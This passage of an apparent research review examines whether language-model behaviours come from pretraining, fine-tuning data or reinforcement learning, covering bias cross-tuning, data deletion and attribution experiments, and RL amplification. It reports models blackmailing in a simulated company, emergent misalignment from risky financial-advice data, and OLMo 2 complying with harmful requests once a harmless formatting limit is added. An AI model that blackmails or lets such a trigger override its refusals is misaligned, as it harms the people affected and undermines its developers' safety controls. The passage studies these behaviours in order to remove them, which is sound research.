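| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
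| Negativity (bad news counts for more than good) | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Information (seeking facts that can't affect the decision) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Belief bias depended almost entirely on the base model, with $E_{\text{base}}$ at about −0.3 and $E_{\text{data}}$ below 0.01. All six OLMo runs had negative scores and all six T5 runs had positive ones. Loss aversion depended on the dataset, with every Tulu-2 run scoring higher than every Flan run. Information bias was strong only in T5 models fine-tuned on Flan, which is an interaction between base model and dataset. Across the 32 biases, the base model had the larger effect on 18 and the dataset on 13, with one tie, although many of these effects are tiny.

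Before fine-tuning, the two base models had belief-bias scores of 0.04 and −0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. Fine-tuning on either dataset moved the two models' scores in opposite directions. The difference appeared only after fine-tuning, but its direction depended on the base model. We would expect this of an elicited behavior, though two datasets are limited evidence for a claim about "many kinds" of fine-tuning data.

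### Seed noise and the clustering scores

Rerunning the same fine-tuning with a new seed often changed the result considerably. The standard deviation across seeds, averaged over the 32 biases, was between 0.08 and 0.13 for the four combinations. OLMo's three Tulu-2 runs scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias, so a researcher with only one run could have reported either sign. With a standard deviation of 0.10, a difference between two averages of six runs has a standard error of

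$$0.10\times\sqrt{\tfrac16+\tfrac16}\approx 0.06$$

An effect smaller than about 0.12 could therefore easily be chance.

To compare whole vectors, Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models once by base model and once by dataset, and measured how well each grouping separated them. Their main measure, the silhouette score, is the average over all models of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is a model's average distance to its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and well separated, and a score near 0 means no separation. Itzhak and colleagues calculated it for the 32 bias scores and again for 6,000 scores from individual scenarios.

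| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scores | Distance within groups, 32 scores | Distance between groups, 32 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| K-Means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 1.203 | 1.334 |

K-Means, an algorithm that groups data without using labels, split the scenario scores into two groups that matched the base models with only two exceptions. Grouping by base model was statistically significant for both sets of scores, while grouping by instruction data was significant only for the scenario scores.

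The base model clearly mattered more than the dataset, but models with the same base were only 11% closer to each other than to the rest. A standard analysis of variance on the published scores of the twelve runs attributes about 20% of the variation to the base model, 13% to the dataset, 11% to their interaction and 56% to the seeds. Dividing the runs at random into two groups of six would account for 9% of the variation on average. Averaging over seeds first raises the base model's share to about 45%, compared with 30% for the dataset. These numbers don't support the claim on Itzhak and colleagues' project page that pretraining "overwhelmingly determines" the bias pattern.

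More seeds would reduce the noise, but the experiment would still have only two base models. It can establish that OLMo and T5 differ, but not how much base models usually differ.

### Does the base model's effect come from its data?

OLMo and T5 differ in much more than their pretraining text. OLMo was trained to predict the next token, while T5 was trained to fill gaps in a passage and has separate parts for reading input and writing output. T5 is also larger. Any of these differences could change how a model responds to an anchor. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge the different architectures as a limitation and don't determine which aspect of pretraining is responsible. Experiments that change only the pretraining text, such as the one by Tice and colleagues, don't have this problem.

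Itzhak and colleagues partly addressed the objection with a second comparison, using six models that other teams had built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are the same size and both predict the next token. Three were fine-tuned on Tulu-2 and three on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The silhouette score was 0.096 with the models grouped by base model, 0.014 by dataset and −0.001 at random. The order is the same as before, but there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in ten. The teams that trained the models may also have used different settings.

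The second comparison helps with another objection, which concerns the fine-tuning method. To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo and T5 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns two narrow matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the narrow matrices, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 64 trains 3% as many numbers as full fine-tuning, and rank 512 trains 25%. Training fewer numbers could weaken the effect of fine-tuning and make the base model look more important.

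Itzhak and colleagues tried LoRA ranks from 64 to 512 and checked that their models achieved at least 85% of the original fine-tuning's gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Their models reproduced the biases less well, and their bias scores had a correlation with the original fine-tuned model's of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, even after averaging over seeds. The original Flan-tuned T5 scored 0.50 on belief bias, but the LoRA versions averaged 0.10. The researchers had also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, so LoRA may not be the only cause of the gap. The Llama2 and Mistral models are better evidence on this point because their developers updated all the weights.

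Similar datasets could also make fine-tuning look unimportant. A swap measures the effect of the differences between two datasets, so swapping identical datasets would have no effect, however much the model learned from them. Itzhak and colleagues note that Flan and Tulu-2 differ in format and purpose. But the Allen Institute built Tulu-2 partly from samples of Flan and ShareGPT, so the datasets overlap in both comparisons.

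### Political stance

Pretraining corpora can resemble each other. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used language models to label the stance of sampled documents on eight policy issues. The stances in four pretraining and midtraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96. Those datasets had 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, while Olmo 3's SFT data had 6.3 times as many. Swapping pretraining corpora might therefore have little effect on a model's politics, while swapping fine-tuning datasets could have a large one.

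An experiment structured like cross-tuning suggests the same thing. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned all parameters of two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 base models, separately on WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT) and Alpaca (synthetic instructions and answers). The researchers then asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

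The models' answers followed the fine-tuning dataset. On immigration, fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers by 38 percentage points, while fine-tuning it on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The smaller Qwen model showed the same contrast. The datasets differ similarly, with 72% of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67% of Alpaca's supportive. Bhatia and colleagues did not measure how much pretraining contributed, and leave that to later work. The neutrality may also be partly a matter of style, since the model that wrote WildChat's responses tended to avoid taking sides.

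The effect of preference tuning in their experiments also depended on how much the paired responses differed in position. DPO on UltraFeedback, a standard dataset whose better and worse responses usually take similar positions, changed the probability of any stance by at most 13 points on the three topics reported. When the researchers built pairs with opposite positions, DPO changed the model's stance much more.

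Comparisons between base and fine-tuned models also suggest a large role for fine-tuning. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave American survey questions to the base and fine-tuned versions of three models. Two base models were near the political center and the third leaned Democratic on the 2022 questions. All three fine-tuned versions came close to the average strong Democrat. The base models mostly gave the same answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so picking options by their position can't explain the scores. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found a leftward shift, but with large uncertainty for the base models.

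These comparisons count any interaction between pretraining and fine-tuning as an effect of fine-tuning, and other evidence suggests that fine-tuning matters less. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same political direction as the later versions. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between models' leanings on Supreme Court cases and those in their fine-tuning data. Political lean probably depends on both pretraining and fine-tuning, with fine-tuning making it stronger and more consistent.

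### Style, refusal and personality

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a classifier could tell which model wrote a text. The classifier identified the right one of four base models 87.3% of the time and the right one of their four fine-tuned versions 96.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It also distinguished Qwen2.5-7B's base and fine-tuned versions with 96.8% accuracy. Base models therefore have recognizable styles, and fine-tuning changes them substantially. The study didn't swap datasets, so it can't show how much of the original style remains or whether two models would write alike after the same fine-tuning.

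For refusal, Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues reporting that SFT also drives the safety properties of Google's Gemini models. This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' results on stance, but the post doesn't describe swapping datasets between base models. There also seems to be no published swap experiment for personality.

The balance may differ because fine-tuning data demonstrates some behaviors more directly than others. Thousands of examples can show a model whether to take sides or how to lay out an answer. Anchoring is a difference between answers to two nearly identical prompts, and ordinary instruction data rarely contains such pairs, so the base model's existing tendencies may have more influence. Loss aversion doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because it followed the dataset even though neither dataset was designed to teach it. Researchers could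 test the explanation by adding to one dataset pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain an anchor, with the same answer for both, and repeating the swap.

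## Can a behavior be removed by removing fine-tuning data?

Swapping whole datasets can show that fine-tuning data matters for a behavior, but not which examples matter. A developer who wants to remove a behavior would usually prefer to find the responsible examples, delete them and fine-tune again. In a 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee tried this on seven behaviors of an assistant built from Olmo 3. For six of them, deleting the examples that looked most responsible generally did no better than deleting the same number at random. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) had more success in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, where removing 30,000 preference pairs reduced a harmful behavior of OLMo 2 by 63%.

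### A small version of Olmo 3's SFT

Repeating Olmo 3's full SFT after every deletion would take too much compute, so Rosser and Lee used a reduced version. They started from the 7B model after midtraining, discarded SFT examples longer than 8,192 tokens, and sampled about 25,000 of the rest (roughly 1% of the full set) in the original proportions. They trained with LoRA at rank 64, which learns a small correction to each frozen weight matrix.

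The resulting model separated its reasoning from its answer correctly in 97.6% of 701 responses, up from 35.2% before SFT. But only 49% of its responses were rated usable, compared with 14.5% for the midtrained model and 98% for the published SFT model. Such a short training run may mostly bring out what the midtrained model could already do, whereas the full SFT could teach more.

Rosser and Lee chose seven behaviors that distinguished the SFT model from the midtrained one:

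- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- giving answers that favor the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

Each behavior had 100 test questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers against a rubric.

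### Four ways to rank the examples

The researchers ranked all 25,000 examples for each behavior with four kinds of attribution method. One was EK-FAC, which estimated how much each example influenced responses that show the behavior. It scored only fine-tuning examples here, so the errors that come from using a final checkpoint to judge pretraining documents do not apply.

The second was a probe. Olmo 3 32B wrote responses that strongly showed the behavior and responses that strongly avoided it. A logistic regression then found the direction $\hat w$ in the network's internal activity that best separated the two groups. If $h(x)$ is the average activity on example $x$, and $\mu$ the average over all training examples, the score is

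$$s_{\text{probe}}(x) = \hat w^{\top}\,(h(x)-\mu)$$

The third method compared how the midtrained model and the SFT model process the same text. For $K$ questions $q_k$ that bring out the behavior, the average shift in activity is

$$v = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(h_{\text{SFT}}(q_k)-h_{\text{mid}}(q_k)\right)$$

An example scores highly if SFT shifted the activity on that example in the same direction:

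$$s_{\text{act}}(x) = \frac{v^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert}\left(h_{\text{SFT}}(x)-h_{\text{mid}}(x)\right)$$

Finally, an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated every example from −5 to 5 on how likely it was to encourage the behavior. The judge was prompted to ignore the topic and look for general tendencies such as deference, hedging and uncritical compliance. Those cues suit some of the seven behaviors better than others, and they seem to be poor indicators of whether an example encourages bold text.

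### Targeted and random deletion

For each behavior and method, Rosser and Lee deleted the top 10% of examples and retrained from the midtrained checkpoint, then repeated this with the top 25%. Deleting 10% had a clear effect only on refusal, and deleting 25% did not help much more.

The result is most surprising for validating feelings. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples, about 50, combine "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", and only 1.2% contain the word "feeling". Deleting 2,500 examples could have removed all of these, but none of the methods made the model less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid. Deleting the roughly 300 examples that contain "feeling" would be a simple further check, because it would not depend on how well any method ranks the examples.

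A drop in one behavior after deleting fine-tuning data is weak evidence about the behavior's source unless the model still answers questions properly. In one run, deleting the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks reduced that behavior. But that run had barely turned the base model into an assistant, and the resulting model scored like the midtrained model on all the other behaviors too. Rosser and Lee found more generally that models with lower behavior scores often had lower scores as assistants.

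The researchers also tested the behavior of presenting both sides by deleting progressively more examples in the order the judge ranked them. The behavior declined, but just as fast as when they deleted examples at random. It evidently depended on how much SFT data the model received, and the judge could not identify any examples that mattered more than the rest.

### The same methods on a known source

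Poor rankings could explain these failures, so Rosser and Lee tested the methods in a case where they knew which examples caused the behavior. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on this mix made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an example of emergent misalignment. They then used each method to select 6,000 of the 12,000 examples for deletion.

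| How the 6,000 deleted examples were chosen | Financial examples left | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activity shift | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 163 | 0% |
| True source labels | 0 | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly work on this problem. EK-FAC deleted many more financial examples than random deletion did, but the rate of harmful behavior was only 1.8 points lower. With 800 test answers per model, that difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The activity-shift method left slightly more financial examples than EK-FAC but half as much harmful behavior. Either it removed the more damaging examples, or results vary considerably between training runs.

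This was an easier problem than removing the seven behaviors. Financial advice is recognizable by its subject, and Xiao and Aranguri cite research showing that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually strong traces in a network's activity, which would help the probe. The deletions were also larger. If Rosser and Lee had deleted only 25% of the mix, even a perfect ranking would have left 3,000 financial examples, about as many as remained after the random deletion that left the rate at 13.9%. Deleting a quarter of the data can therefore fail to remove a taught behavior if the examples that teach it are common. Examples that teach bold text could be that common, but examples that teach validating feelings are very unlikely to be.

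### Producing the behaviors from unrelated data

Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the midtrained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. The two resulting models presented both sides of issues, leaned liberal and showed most of the other behaviors. They used bold text and validated feelings less often than the model trained on the full sample, and neither fine-tuning run increased refusals.

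These runs are more informative than the deletions because they don't depend on a ranking. Few coding problems can contain a lesson about sympathy or politics. If training on these problems is enough to produce the behavior, no particular group of conversations is necessary for it.

Refusal weakened when the researchers deleted the examples chosen by the judge or the probe, and recovered when they added such examples to the coding data. A model trained on the coding data plus the top 25% of these examples refused more often than one trained on the full sample without its top 10%. Adding equally many random examples instead would show how much of the recovery comes from the selected examples and how much from broader training data.

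In the most direct intervention, Rosser and Lee removed the markers that produce bold text from the training data, kept the examples otherwise unchanged, and retrained the model. The share of answers with bold text did not fall. The model could still have inferred a heavily formatted style from the headings and lists that presumably remained.

This result is in dispute. A commenter who tried a quick replication with Claude's help found that removing bold did reduce bolding when the edit covered the right data. The commenter understood the original experiment to have edited only coding examples, although the post describes removing every bold marker. The original experiment also found a large increase in bolding, from 29% before SFT to 96% after it, which the replication did not reproduce. With chat formatting, the midtrained model in the replication already used bold in 69% of answers. The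 commenter warned that different test questions could explain this and that the replication might contain mistakes, and asked for the original code. Until someone compares the two versions, the bold experiment is weak support for any theory.

### An existing character or a thinly spread signal

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for why deletion fails. In the first, SFT teaches the behaviors through faint signals spread across nearly all the examples, so removing any one subset has little effect. In the second, the midtrained model already contains one or more assistant characters with these habits, and almost any SFT data makes the model adopt such a character, including its habits.

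The second explanation is plausible for Olmo 3 because its midtraining data overlaps with its SFT data. In one test, the researchers helped the midtrained model act as an assistant without training it. They started its reasoning with the word "Okay" and, separately, counted only usable answers. Together, these measures moved every behavior towards the SFT model's level and closed the gap completely for some. Clear gaps remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, the same three behaviors that were weaker after training on code. Starting with "Okay" did not increase refusal at all.

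In a second test, Rosser and Lee took responses in which the published SFT model showed a behavior, cut them off just before the behavior appeared, and had both the SFT model and the midtrained model continue the text. For most behaviors, the two models continued similarly. The exceptions were validating feelings and refusal, so Rosser and Lee think the model learned these two during SFT.

| Behavior | SFT on code alone | Midtrained model, when acting as an assistant | Midtrained model, continuing a cut-off response | Deleting top-ranked SFT examples |
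|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No increase | Clear gap from SFT model | Behavior largely missing | Better than random |
| Validating feelings | Weaker than after full sample | Clear gap | Behavior largely missing | No better than random |
| Bold text | Weaker than after full sample | Clear gap | Not reported as missing | No better than random |
| The other four | Present | Gap smaller or gone | Mostly present | Generally no better than random |

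In the cut-off test, a fully trained assistant wrote the beginning of each response, and an opening that lays out one side of an argument makes the other side a natural continuation. The test therefore shows that the midtrained model can produce the behavior in a suitable context, but not how often it would create that context itself.

One commenter pointed out that Olmo's midtraining data resembles its final SFT mix, which makes the starting checkpoint a poor stand-in for an untrained base model. For this reason, Rosser and Lee had already repeated some experiments from the checkpoint before midtraining. That checkpoint produced usable assistant answers only 0.6% of the time, and starting its answers with "Okay" did not help. It became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviors after four times as much SFT as the midtrained model had received.

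When training started from this earlier checkpoint, deleting data was somewhat more effective at removing the behaviors, especially validating feelings when the researchers deleted 10% of the data. Narrow training on code or reasoning also reproduced the behaviors less completely. Both differences fit the idea that midtraining had already taught the model part of the assistant character. But deletion still worked less well than Rosser and Lee had expected, even though this model had never seen the midtraining data. Either ordinary web text contains enough assistant-like writing to teach the character, or SFT spreads the signal across its examples as in the first explanation, or both.

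Another commenter connected the result to experiments on hidden signals in generated data, in which a preference survives the deletion of every example that seems to express it. The commenter proposed that traces of a character are scattered through the text in forms people can't recognize. This would combine the two explanations, with the base model supplying the character and faint cues throughout the SFT data selecting it. A further exchange clarified that the experiments filtered fine-tuning data, so they don't contradict the lasting effects that O'Brien and colleagues found from filtering technical knowledge out of pretraining data.

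### Replacing responses instead of deleting examples

Google DeepMind's interpretability team encountered the same problem with Gemini. Its post *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, which Bhatia and colleagues cite, reported that versions trained only with pretraining and SFT scored much like the production models on safety tests. Filtering the SFT data therefore seemed a promising way to change Gemini's behavior. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reported that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly, and examined why.

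One of the behaviors was date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026. The researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, paired with different responses. The model learned to doubt the date when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not when they came from Olmo's own dataset, so the behavior depended on the responses and not just the prompts.

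The team then looked at the 734 prompts where either response mentions a date. Date confusion appeared when these prompts had Gemini responses and the others had Olmo responses, and disappeared when the two were swapped. But when they deleted the 734 prompts and kept the Gemini responses on the rest, date confusion hardly changed. They found a similar pattern with 540 role-play prompts for blackmail in a simulated company.

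A simple invented model reproduces this pattern. Suppose that, when a question involves dates, the model's tendency to doubt them is a weighted average of the evidence in its training examples:

$$\text{tendency} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A Gemini response counts as $y_i=1$ and an Olmo response as $y_i=0$. Examples that mention dates have weight 1. The other 9,266 have weight 0.02 because they contain only faint hints of the same character. Their combined weight is about 185.

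| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Predicted tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 100% |
| Deleted | Gemini | 100% |
| Olmo | Gemini | 20% |
| Gemini | Olmo | 80% |
| Deleted | Olmo | 0% |

Deleting examples removes strong evidence for the behavior but leaves nothing to contradict the weak evidence, whereas replacing them adds strong evidence against the behavior. Under this model, the tendency should also rise in proportion to the share of Gemini responses in a random mixture. Date confusion rose smoothly in this way, but blackmail fit the pattern less closely and needed fewer Gemini examples.

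Google DeepMind's researchers similarly think deletion fails because the model still learns related behavior from the remaining examples. They could not tell whether it infers a whole character from those examples or generalizes from milder instances that the filter missed. They also list a possibility that neither of Rosser and Lee's explanations covers, which is that the SFT prompts may contain little information about how to behave in the test situation. The model would then fall back on tendencies from pretraining, and deleting more examples would not add the missing information.

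As in the four-run example, the conclusion depends on the baseline. The date prompts look necessary for the behavior when researchers replace the responses to them, but unnecessary when researchers delete the prompts.

### A harmful behavior traced to preference pairs

Xiao and Aranguri studied a behavior that OLMo 2 7B acquired during preference tuning with DPO. The tuned model still refused many harmful requests, but it sometimes complied if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. In an example from *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire's own account of the work, a user asks for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The DPO model always refuses the original request but complies 95% of the time when the user adds a 50-word limit. The SFT checkpoint refuses both versions.

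Nobody had introduced this behavior on purpose. The DPO dataset contains 378,341 pairs of responses from a pool of 20 language models. GPT-4o graded the responses to each prompt. The highest-rated one became the accepted response, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected response. In some pairs, the accepted response complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses, so training on them rewards compliance.

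To find such pairs, the researchers represent both the change in behavior and each training pair as a direction in the activity of the SFT checkpoint. Let $\bar a(p,r)$ be the average activity over response $r$ to prompt $p$. If the SFT model gives response $r_0$ and the DPO model gives $r_1$, the change in behavior is

$$v_{\text{behavior}} = \bar a(p,r_1) - \bar a(p,r_0)$$

For a training pair $d$ with prompt $p_d$, accepted response $r_d^+$ and rejected response $r_d^-$, the corresponding direction is

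$$v_d = \bar a(p_d,r_d^+) - \bar a(p_d,r_d^-)$$

A pair's score is the cosine similarity of its two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point opposite ways. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behavior vector over 150 prompts where the DPO model complied only if the formatting instruction was present and the SFT model did not comply. Adding this average to the SFT model's activations raised its compliance on such prompts from 0% to 29%, but hardly changed its compliance with harmful requests that lacked the instruction. The average vector therefore captures this specific behavior reasonably well.

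They then deleted the highest-ranked pairs, or swapped their accepted and rejected labels, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. The table gives the rate of harmful responses to 120 real user prompts with such instructions, with 100 responses sampled per prompt. With the data unchanged, the rate was 7.63%. LESS is a form of gradient similarity. The judge ranks pairs by how much more toxic the accepted response is than the rejected one.

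| Ranking method | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| Activity direction | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |
| LLM judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |

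Deleting 3,000 pairs chosen by the judge, 0.8% of the data, halved the rate of the behavior. The activity direction did best with 30,000 pairs, where deletion lowered the rate by 63% and swapping lowered it by 78%. It was also the cheapest method, at about $30 to rank the whole dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

Swapping 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate by 35%, so some of the improvement from swapping does not depend on finding the right pairs. Swapping also lowered the GSM8K score from 72.5 to about 68 with every method, including random choice, while deletion caused no clear loss. The error estimates reflect variation among prompts but not among training runs. The three random deletions ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%, so the large difference between random and targeted deletion is reliable, but small differences between ranking methods are not.

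The researchers also deleted every pair containing a response from any of four source models overrepresented among the top-ranked pairs. One such deletion lowered the rate to 1.17%, an 85% reduction. But the four models had written the accepted response in about 24% of all pairs, so this deletion removed far more than 30,000 pairs, and the researchers did not compare it with a random deletion of the same size.

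Xiao and Aranguri describe the top-ranked pairs as mislabeled. That seems right for a request to spread falsehoods but is less clear for others. Goodfire's five highest-ranked examples include a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the lowest-ranked ones include a refusal to write a sarcastic review of a children's television show. The dataset is inconsistent about what to refuse, and the model learned a boundary between refusing and complying that no one intended.

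### Telling taught from elicited behavior in practice

The clearest sign of a taught behavior is a difference between targeted and random deletion. Let $v_{\text{random}}$ and $v_{\text{targeted}}$ be the rates after deleting equal numbers of examples:

$$G = v_{\text{random}} - v_{\text{targeted}}$$

For OLMo 2, deleting the judge's top 3,000 pairs gives $G = 6.78 - 3.48 = 3.3$ points, almost half the rate after random deletion. A large $G$ shows that particular examples matter, provided that the model remains a competent assistant and the result holds across training seeds. A $G$ near zero may occur because the ranking is poor, the deletion is too small, or the remaining examples are enough to produce the behavior. In the financial-advice test, $G$ for the same behavior and data was 13.9 points when the judge ranked the examples but only 1.8 when EK-FAC ranked them.

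Training on unrelated data helps distinguish these causes. If coding problems produce the behavior as strongly as the full SFT set does, the behavior is probably elicited, and a better ranking would not have helped. The test is worth repeating with responses from a different model, because code written by one teacher could carry faint traces of that teacher's character. If unrelated data does not produce the behavior but a recognizable group of examples does, as with refusal, the behavior is probably taught.

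Both clear successes with ordinary training data involve refusal. The OLMo 2 model could already write an insult or a false rumor before DPO, and the preference pairs changed when it would do so. Individual fine-tuning examples may matter most when they set a boundary between similar requests, because general knowledge of how assistants behave doesn't determine where that boundary lies. This fits Glass and colleagues' finding that SFT restored most refusals with about one relevant example in a thousand.

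Validating feelings fits neither category neatly, because the midtrained model did not do it when continuing a cut-off response, yet deleting the top-ranked SFT examples did not remove it. Date confusion likewise depended on the fine-tuning responses but persisted after the most relevant ones were deleted. A model can learn a behavior from so many examples that no practical filter removes it. In that case, rewriting the responses to the relevant prompts will probably work better than filtering, because it teaches the model what to do instead.

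## Does reinforcement learning create behavior or amplify what was there?

Deleting or rewriting examples requires a finished dataset, which reinforcement learning (RL) does not have. The model writes its own responses during RL, so pretraining data influences the trained model through both the starting parameters and the responses that the grader rewards.

These two routes are hard to separate. A researcher could save one model's responses and train another model on them, but that would be training on fixed data instead of ordinary RL. Deleting a single response causes a similar problem, because the next update would produce slightly different parameters and the model would write different responses from then on.

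### How rewards magnify an early difference

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives a simple mathematical model of the process. RLVR stands for RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. In Liu's account, the language model chooses among a fixed set of solution strategies, and training shifts probability towards the more successful ones. If the base model uses strategy $j$ with probability $w_0(j)$, and the strategy solves a share $f_j$ of the problems, then after an amount $\tau$ of training the probability is

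$$w_\tau(j) = \frac{w_0(j)\,e^{\tau f_j}}{\sum_i w_0(i)\,e^{\tau f_i}}$$

Suppose there are two strategies. Strategy A solves 60% of the problems and strategy B solves 20%. The base model uses strategy A in 1% of its attempts if its corpus contained certain documents, and in 0.1% if it didn't.

| Amount of RL ($\tau$) | Use of A, with the documents | Use of A, without them | Difference in points |
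|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 36% | 5% | 30 |
| 20 | 97% | 75% | 22 |
| 30 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.5 |

The documents' effect grows more than thirtyfold and then nearly disappears, so how much we should attribute to pretraining depends on when RL stops. In the earlier one-parameter example, by contrast, fine-tuning on fixed data could only shrink an effect of pretraining. If the base model's probability of using A were exactly zero, RL could not raise it.

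In practice, RL samples a small group of responses to each prompt. With the documents, 7.7% of groups of eight include at least one response that uses A, compared with 0.8% without them. A can't earn a reward in a group where it never appears, so the documents also affect how soon A first earns one.

### One pretraining format takes over

To observe this process with known data, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. Almost all the mixtures contained mathematical web pages and code, plus one or more of these question-and-answer sets:

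- TinyGSM: 12.3 million problems with code solutions by GPT-3.5
- OpenMathInstruct1: 1.8 million problems with code solutions by Mixtral-8x7B
- OpenMathInstruct2: 14 million problems with solutions in ordinary language by Llama 3.1 405B

Each set has a recognizable format, so the researchers could tell which one a response resembled. They then trained the models with RL on GSM8K's school math problems, rewarding only correct answers.

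A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during its first pass over the problems, when its accuracy also rose most. By the end of training, however, its chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly. A stronger penalty for departing from the base model's output prevented this fall and preserved some answers in ordinary language, while accuracy on the first attempt was similar.

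The most common format before RL did not always dominate afterward. One small model began with 62% of its responses in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but it converged on TinyGSM's, which gave more correct answers. Doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining left the base model's mix of formats about the same, but it made OpenMathInstruct1's format dominant after RL, and the final model was less accurate.

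The larger model's behavior also did not match Liu's formula. It converged on ordinary language, even though this was its least common format at the start and the TinyGSM format was more accurate. The formula holds each strategy's success rate fixed, but RL can also improve a model's work within a format, perhaps faster in some formats than in others. Zhao and colleagues saw this improvement in a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone. The model became more accurate and its outputs more uniform, settling on one kind of quotation mark in its code comments.

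They also tested 1-billion-parameter models on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, before and after RL on GSM8K.

| Question-and-answer data in pretraining | MATH-500 before RL | MATH-500 after RL |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| All three | 33.4% | 43.8% |

Adding OpenMathInstruct2 to TinyGSM raised the score by 28.6 points before RL and by 34.0 points after it, a positive interaction of 5.4 points. In relative terms, RL doubled the score without OpenMathInstruct2 but raised it by only 31% with it, so the interaction is negative on a logarithmic scale. On either scale, most of the final 43.6% score depends on the pretraining mixture.

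### Solving a problem once in many attempts

Zhao and colleagues' models got better on the first attempt but worse over 64, and this pattern is central to a dispute about whether RL teaches a model to reason in new ways. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

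and the score for a test is the average over its problems. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and RL raises this to 90% on six of them but lowers it to zero on the other four. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, while pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 60%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL models solved more problems when given few attempts, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily declined.

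Lucky guesses could inflate these scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard GSM8K problems. The base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because code must pass a set of tests.

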